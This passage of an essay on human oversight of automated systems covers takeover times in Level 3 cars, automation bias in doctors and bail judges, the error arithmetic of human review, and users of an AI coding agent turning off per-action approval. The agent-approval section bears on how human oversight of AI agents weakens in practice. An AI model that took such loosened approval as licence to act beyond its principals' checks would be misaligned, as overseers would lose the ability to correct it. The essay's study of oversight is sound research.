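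Wood and colleagues nevertheless keep decision support and autonomous weapons apart, because criticisms of one don't always apply to the other. This is a fair objection to simply extending the directive to targeting software. Weapons reviews are designed to check whether a weapon will hit what it should and stop when it should. For targeting software, it matters more whether officers can detect a wrong recommendation in the time they have. Supporters of the influence view can accept this and ask for a separate review of the software and its users together. In the meantime, the law of armed conflict still requires attackers who use such software to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, but it doesn't make anyone test the software first.

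### Objections

Influence is difficult to measure. The recruiter's 95 matches may mean that she defers to the ranking, or that she and the software both recognise good applicants. To tell which, the employer would need to know what she would have decided without the ranking. Suppose she judges a similar batch of 100 before seeing the ranking. If she agrees with it 90 times, the ranking may be changing as few as five decisions, but if she agrees only 70 times, it is changing at least 25.

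Employers can run this check on a sample, so the difficulty doesn't rule out the approach. Under the first of Colorado's August standards, a judgment recorded before the output appeared would have counted as evidence against influence. A presumption also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records, rather than on the applicant, who has only a rejection letter. Still, a company with ten employees is unlikely to test its recruiter this way and will probably just send the notices.

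The same August standard also counted a decision that contradicted the output as evidence against influence. If disagreement helps a company avoid regulation, managers may encourage staff to override good recommendations occasionally to improve the statistics. A test based on what else the person considered, like California's, avoids this problem.

Businesses object mainly to breadth. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that Colorado's presumption goes beyond the statute, complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve more months. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules. The statute already excludes spell-checkers, calculators, routine scheduling and much else, so the claim that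 it burdens harmless tools needs examples. The complaint about costs is better founded, because without an estimate nobody can say whether the notices are worth what they cost.

Another objection is that people who follow good advice haven't given up the decision. A doctor who follows a well-tested guideline 95 times in 100 may be acting correctly. A rule based on how much a tool influences decisions would burden the most reliable tools most, because those are the ones people rightly follow. Some philosophers defend such deference. Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fritz that argues for deferring to decision support under certain conditions.

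This objection is right that a high rate of agreement doesn't prove negligence, but the tool still needs scrutiny. If people are right to follow a system nearly every time, they will also follow nearly all of its mistakes, so someone should have looked for those mistakes beforehand. A pilot can reasonably obey TCAS because an authority has tested and certified it. The recruiter usually has only the vendor's assurance that the ranking is sound, and in August 2026 Colorado was still asking the public whether developers should have to disclose that they had done no testing.

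## The view against keeping people on standby, and whether they can take over in time

A recruiter who nearly always follows a ranking still handles every application. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car may have nothing to do for weeks, and then have a few seconds to start driving in motorway traffic. Some engineers object to any arrangement where the system does the work and a person waits in case it can't. They accept a car that gives an active driver a lot of help, or one that never needs its passenger to take over.

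### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge raised this objection before there were automated cars, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers ran the routine and operators stepped in when something went wrong. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. Operators therefore still have to handle the rare, difficult situations, but without the easy work that used to prepare them.

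Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a novice when he takes over. Instead of bringing the process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, he may overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so he needs more skill than usual.

A person who takes over from an automated system needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. They probably weren't watching closely beforehand either. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a growing fault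 by compensating for it. For example, a car that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre may feel normal until the system can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the machine must respond reliably, and if no machine can, nobody should build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. A well-practised person can handle slower failures. This scheme is hard to apply to cars. A car can stop, unlike an airliner in flight, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may be dangerous.

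### Google's tests with its own employees

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were filming them. One of them still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone, according to Google's account, quoted by Inverse. Google concluded that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work.

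Google's car unit, the predecessor of Waymo, stopped developing features that required a driver to take control in dangerous situations, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, Reuters, 2017). John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, later described footage of test users napping, putting on make-up and handling their phones at up to 56 mph. CleanTechnica (2017) dates the experiments to 2013 and quotes him as saying that such users find it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness".

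The tests are good evidence that people stop paying attention, even on camera. They are weaker evidence about whether people can recover in time, because the published accounts include no takeover times or comparison group. The volunteers also had to watch the road throughout, which is closer to Level 2, whereas a Level 3 user may look away. CleanTechnica reports that the company based its decision on liability as well as safety, because it thought such a system would involve too much liability.

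### How long people take to respond

Researchers have measured takeovers in more detail, mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the participant reads or watches a film while the simulated car drives itself, until an alert sounds because of an obstacle ahead. The researchers measure how long she takes to respond and how well she then drives.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify that input by a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or brake pedal pressure beyond 10 per cent. A driver can meet this low threshold while still working out what is in front of her.

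The largest collection of data is an older one, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which covered 520 takeover cases. Liang and colleagues report that its mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The means for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These are averages over groups of drivers, so some people took longer still.

Takeovers in real cars look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers' test drivers are trained and expect trouble, so we can't infer that ordinary owners would be this quick.

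Talking on the phone made little difference to drivers' takeover times in one older experiment. The table lists mean takeover times and their standard deviations, which indicate how much individual drivers varied.

| Study | Drivers and task | Traffic | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Körber et al., 2016 | Young, no task | Light | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Körber et al., 2016 | Young, phone conversation | Light | 2.76 | 0.88 |
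| Körber et al., 2016 | Young, no task | Heavy | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Körber et al., 2016 | Young, phone conversation | Heavy | 3.66 | 1.24 |
| Li et al., 2018 | Young, reading | Light | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Li et al., 2018 | Older, reading | Light | 4.33 | 1.84 |

Heavy traffic added about a second, while the conversation added less than a fifth of a second. Talking leaves the eyes free, but carmakers sell Level 3 as a chance to do things that require looking away from the road. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. The readers in the table were also slower, but they faced no immediate danger and may not have hurried.

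### What ten seconds covers

Under R157, the UN rule for Level 3 lane keeping, a driver who doesn't respond to an ordinary takeover request has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to make her first input travels about 45 metres at the lower speed and 98 metres at the higher one, so she seems to have plenty of distance left.

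The system can give ten seconds' notice only of events it can predict ten seconds ahead. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects the load 250 metres away will reach it in about seven seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car could stop in about 93 metres. The average driver would travel slightly further than that before touching the controls.

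A sudden hazard is therefore a poor reason to keep someone on standby, since the car has to deal with it before the person can. This is a problem for advocates of Level 3, because a car that can't handle sudden hazards relies on a person who will often be too late. A car that handles them and also stops safely when nobody responds needs the person much less. The person is still useful in some cases, such as when the car would otherwise have to stop in a tunnel.

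### Why the mean is the wrong figure to design for

If a manufacturer allowed the older readers in the table their mean time of 4.33 seconds, many of them would not have started to steer or brake when the time ran out. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning most people respond fairly quickly but some take much longer. If the readers' times follow a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed distribution, about 42 per cent of them would need longer than the mean, about 8 per cent more than seven seconds, and about 1 per cent more than ten.

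If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 takeover requests a day to people like these, more than a hundred requests a day would get no response within ten seconds. A manufacturer should therefore decide what share of drivers it will accept not responding in time, work out how long the others need, and design the car to cope when a driver doesn't respond in time.

The driver also needs time to do something useful after the first input. Liang and colleagues compare experiments whose recommended total periods, usually called time budgets, range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these budgets exceed the takeover time by six seconds. Researchers often use a budget of seven seconds, but a 2013 study by Gold and others found that drivers who had seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation.

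Giving every driver a very long warning doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and others, drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took over in 2.07 seconds on average, while those with 11 seconds took 3.47. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each takeover time from the traffic and the driver's state, then add a buffer. This could work well for planned exits, though they admit researchers still need to measure how time budgets, takeover times and outcomes are related.

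### How well people drive after taking over

Drivers who have very little time to take over respond fast but tend to overreact, for instance by swerving. With more time, up to a point, they drive more steadily and crash less often. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a finding by Zeeb and others that takeover time alone doesn't indicate whether a takeover is safe, because visual and mental load also affect how well people drive afterwards. In a complicated situation, drivers need longer to understand what is happening, but not much longer to get their hands back on the wheel, which is partly a reflex.

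Researchers disagree about what counts as driving well. Liang and colleagues found 38 different measures, some of which conflict. One is how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. A longer time looks safer, but a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for her and may endanger the car behind. These differences make it hard to combine the results into a single estimate of how often takeovers fail. The experiments show that many people can respond within ten seconds, but they provide much less evidence about how many then drive safely on a real motorway.

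### Attention at Level 2

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching already, so nobody should need to call her back. But her attention tends to drift as she gets used to the system. In a field trial published in 2021, researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, followed drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

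Warnings help to some extent. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually reacted within seconds, and after the first week far fewer warnings escalated. But the researchers cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the drivers were paying more attention. The drivers may just have learned how to stop the warnings.

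A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a stricter check on attention than a sensor in the steering wheel. S&P Global reports that BMW's newer system lets the driver confirm a lane change with a glance. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. When the IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it rated 11 poor.

China's new standard requires monitoring at Level 3 as well. The car must check that the driver is seated and belted, and must judge her ability to take over by at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that each cycle of this assessment may last up to 30 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels a kilometre in that time. The check might detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but could easily do so too late for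 her to be ready when the takeover request sounds.

### What happens to skill

Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants might be relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen with drivers. Today's Level 3 users learned to drive in ordinary cars, while someone who grows up with automation may have little experience of driving in heavy rain or handling a skid. There is little direct evidence yet, because few people have owned a Level 3 car for long.

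Evidence from aviation is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In a 2014 study by Casner and others, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without the usual display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If drivers are similar, they may still be able to steer after years of automation but be slower to see that a lorry ahead is about to change lanes.

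Doctors may lose skill even when a system only advises them. Budzyń and others (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop. The finding is still a warning for those who would rather have people do a task with a system's advice than stand by while the system does it, because people who are fully engaged in a task can also come to depend on help.

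### Why airline pilots manage it

Airline flying is the best argument against a general ban on standby roles. Pilots spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot, yet researchers at MIT estimated only one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022. Maintenance, air traffic control and aircraft design account for much of this safety, but the record would be hard to explain if people were very bad at supervising machines.

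Chris Urmson, who led Google's car project, said it was hard to stay vigilant "if you're untrained", as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car’s Computer Got Smarter In 2015*. Airline pilots regularly practise failures in simulators, work in pairs and follow checklists, while a car owner may have had no training beyond reading part of the manual. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, writing that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. From January 2027, China's mandatory standard for Level 2 systems will include requirements for user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Even a good course won't give car owners nearly as much practice as pilots get.

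Pilots also tend to have more time than Level 3 users. If the autopilot switches off at cruising altitude, the crew may have minutes to work out why. When they have only seconds, as with a TCAS warning, they perform a manoeuvre they have practised. A Level 3 user has to respond about as quickly but can't prepare by rehearsing one manoeuvre, because the right response depends on the traffic.

Even trained pilots sometimes fail to take over in time. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew never understood what was happening and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Training also doesn't guarantee that a driver will pay attention. The paid test driver in the 2018 Tempe crash had been looking at her phone.

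### Why carmakers are leaving Level 3, and why China is starting

Opponents of standby roles might see support for their view in the German car market. BMW dropped its Level 3 feature from the updated 7 Series in 2026, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The option cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz also shelved its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis had already stopped its programme in 2025.

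None of these companies said that drivers had failed to take over in time. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value for customers and the difficulty of certifying the system state by state in the United States. It also plans a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which suggests that it does not consider standby drivers too dangerous. BMW's head of development has said the company would return to Level 3 if it found a viable business model.

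Safety and cost are hard to separate completely, though. To move from its new Level 2 system to Level 3, Mercedes-Benz would mainly have to add expensive backup steering, braking and power, because the car must keep working after a failure while the driver takes over. The manufacturer and the driver may also both face claims if a request to take over comes too late or the driver doesn't respond, and the National Law Review attributes some carmakers' retreat to this risk.

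BMW and Mercedes-Benz are replacing Level 3 with Level 2 systems that handle more kinds of road, and BMW can offer its system in 60 countries. The change doesn't remove the human weakness that Bainbridge described, because buyers will get a car that does more of the driving in more places but will have to watch it all the time.

China is only beginning to try Level 3 cars. The first two in its trial programme are a BAIC model, which may drive itself at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, and a Changan model, which may do so in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Drivers may look away briefly but may not leave the seat, unfasten the belt or close their eyes for long. If they do, the car prompts them to take over, though a sleeping driver may not respond. The Changan car has backups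 for seven functions, including steering and braking, and can stop by itself after a single failure. At first only trial participants could use such cars, and a Changan manager told People's Daily in February 2026 that ordinary consumers couldn't yet buy one.

More manufacturers are now preparing for Level 3 driving. Volkswagen began road tests in Hefei in October 2026 and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). By December, BYD had a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) describes the driver's role as "eyes-off, mind-on". Google's volunteers couldn't maintain roughly that kind of attention, even though they had promised to keep their eyes on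 the road. He Xiaopeng, chief executive of the carmaker XPeng, has said he would like to skip Level 3 for Level 4, according to World Journal's *自駕安全 中國公布強制國家標準 明年7月上路* (2026), although his company also has a licence to test Level 3.

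## Whether a person with the final say catches the system's errors

A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations usually has minutes for each case, while the driver of a Level 3 automated car may have only a few seconds to respond. But having enough time doesn't guarantee that her review reduces the bank's wrong decisions, because she may overrule the model when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

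### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs, and spoils a share *f* of the correct ones by changing them to something wrong. The remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she made:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the officer corrects half of the model's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications, she corrects 50 of them and introduces 18 errors among the other 900, so her review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. The bank then buys a better model that is wrong about only 20 applications in 1,000. At the same rates, she corrects 10 errors but introduces about 20, so her review now raises the error rate from 2% to 2.96%.

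Review makes no difference to the error rate when she corrects as many outputs as she spoils, which means that ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e = f / (d + f)

For this officer, the break-even point is a model error rate of 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. Her review helps if the model is wrong more often than that and does harm if it is wrong less often. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of d to f, so it is the same for a colleague who corrects a quarter of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs.

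| Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Review helps if the system's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A bank with a good model may gain more by teaching officers when to accept its recommendations than by teaching them to spot more of its errors.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, the break-even point in the example falls from 3.8% to about 0.4%. Review can then be worthwhile even for a very accurate system.

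The formula also treats d and f as fixed, although people who rarely see an error tend to stop looking for one. As the model improves, the officer may correct a smaller share of its errors and overrule it less often when it is right. If she ends up approving everything the model recommends, d and f are both zero, and the bank is paying for a review that changes nothing. In these terms, Green objects to oversight policies because lawmakers assume a high d without measuring it.

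### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that compared people, AI and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average results in standard deviations, which makes studies with different measures comparable. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

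Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. The combination did better than people alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). We would expect the loss in the second case, because a reviewer of a strong system has few errors to correct and many correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

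That meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest. Most of its experiments predate the best language models, and many used simple classifiers, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also note in *Confirmation bias* that the loss against the better of the two disappeared when Vaccaro and her co-authors looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

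In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. This meta-analysis updates itself as new papers appear, and the 26 October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 effects. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), and the gap was larger than in the earlier analysis.

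The second figure is less certain because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. It comes from 171 effects in 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest. When the researchers excluded eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

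AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent from another developer found no wrong figures in 30 papers, but two AI models may make the same mistakes.

"The better of the two alone" is also a demanding standard. A hospital deciding whether to keep its doctors in charge may not know whether they or the software would do better. The researchers pick the better one afterwards from the same results, which favours whichever side was lucky in that experiment. And many of the experiments involve writing or other creative work, which is quite different from approving or rejecting a finished recommendation.

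One finding suggests that people are more useful doing part of the work than checking everything. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, and this held against both standards of comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this analysis was exploratory and can't establish cause. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding still makes sense, because a person who does a different part of the work can contribute something the system didn't, rather than only agree or disagree with it.

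### Doctors who received wrong advice

An average over all cases doesn't show what people do when the system is wrong, so some researchers have planted errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products may be wrong much less often than this invented one, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists are misled at work.

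Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

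The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the flawed set did no harm on the three patients for whom its advice was right, the physicians lost about 28 points on the other three. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI. In an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations did push accuracy significantly below its normal level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

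*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how physicians responded to errors the AI made on its own. 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

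When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, but the difference is worrying because developers add citations so that users can check the answers. The physicians did check, and most still switched to the wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

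We can also calculate how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, or 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so d is about 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer, so f is about 10%. Their final error rate was therefore 17.4%, higher than CORA's. With these values of d and f, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about 24% of the time. However, the physicians had only the text of an exam question, while in a clinic they could have examined the patient.

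Trials of diagnosis with language models fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after them. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

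A trial in pathology had a more reassuring result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction. The number is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. The 12 cases are still 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong.

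### Judges who override a risk score

In the United States, bail judges decide whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the number who miss court or get arrested again. Many judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation but are free to ignore both.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how well judges in one large city used this freedom. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. For each judge, the researchers estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or committed new offences if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They held the share of defendants released constant so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient.

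The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to infer how those jailed by strict judges would probably have behaved.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

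The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court couldn't identify its best judges by seniority.

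The 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues measures errors only in terms of risk, because these judges must by law consider only risk. It therefore can't be used to assess whether a judge showed mercy well. But its findings are evidence against the common assumption that letting people override a system is harmless because they will do so only when they know better.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

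The wording of the advice also affects judges. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) explains that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions in Kentucky even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright, who studied the change, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that judges worry less about blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision. If so, some judges follow the advice because it protects them, whether or not they think it is right.

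### Child-welfare screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score for each report of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. For a time, the software calculated some scores incorrectly, and nobody had told the screeners. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

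The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match that information.

This evidence comes from one county and covers one kind of fault, and a screener may find it easier to notice a score that contradicts the file than one that is wrong for a subtler reason. Having information that the algorithm lacks makes good review possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the judges had such information and most of them used it badly.

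### Radiologists and the MASAI trial

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and co-authors separately tested how AI predictions and contextual information about the patient affected professional radiologists' decisions. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions made a correct decision more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the contextual information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow in the image misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement makes the radiologist more confident in a wrong answer.

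Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to both. The MASAI trial has since tested a less drastic way of dividing the work in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and to mark suspicious areas for the radiologists.

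*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers and followed them for two years. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

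The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds because the last screening missed them or they were not yet visible. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

MASAI is the strongest evidence here that people and AI can work well together, because it was large, took place in ordinary screening and tracked the women's outcomes. But it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no AI-only group, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, or whether the software would have done as well without them. The AI also directed the radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, so they did more than check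 its verdict on every image. This is close to the division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues associate with better results.

### How users of AI agents approve actions

Software developers who work with an AI agent may have to review its actions many times a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before each action, such as running a command. Users can change the settings so that it acts without asking, and Anthropic published figures in 2026 on how often they do so.

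New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions.

These users are moving from approving actions in advance to interrupting the system when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the interruptions tend to come during complex tasks or when something seems unusual. That is a sensible use of limited attention. But part of the increase may occur simply because users who no longer get approval requests have to interrupt to correct anything.

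Automatic approval may have grown for reasons other than carelessness. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

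The published figures describe users' habits but don't show how many harmful actions users approved or how many good ones they blocked, so we can't calculate d or f from them. They do show that many people stop approving every step when they have the choice. Users have a strong incentive to do so, because they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic.

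### When review helps

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the system lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could question a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, much of the gain probably came from people using their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This advantage shrinks as models' factual knowledge improves. In a new experiment, participants checked a model's answers by searching online, and became more confident even in answers that were wrong. A loan officer who only rereads the model's summary is in a similar position, but one who opens the original records or phones the applicant may learn something new.

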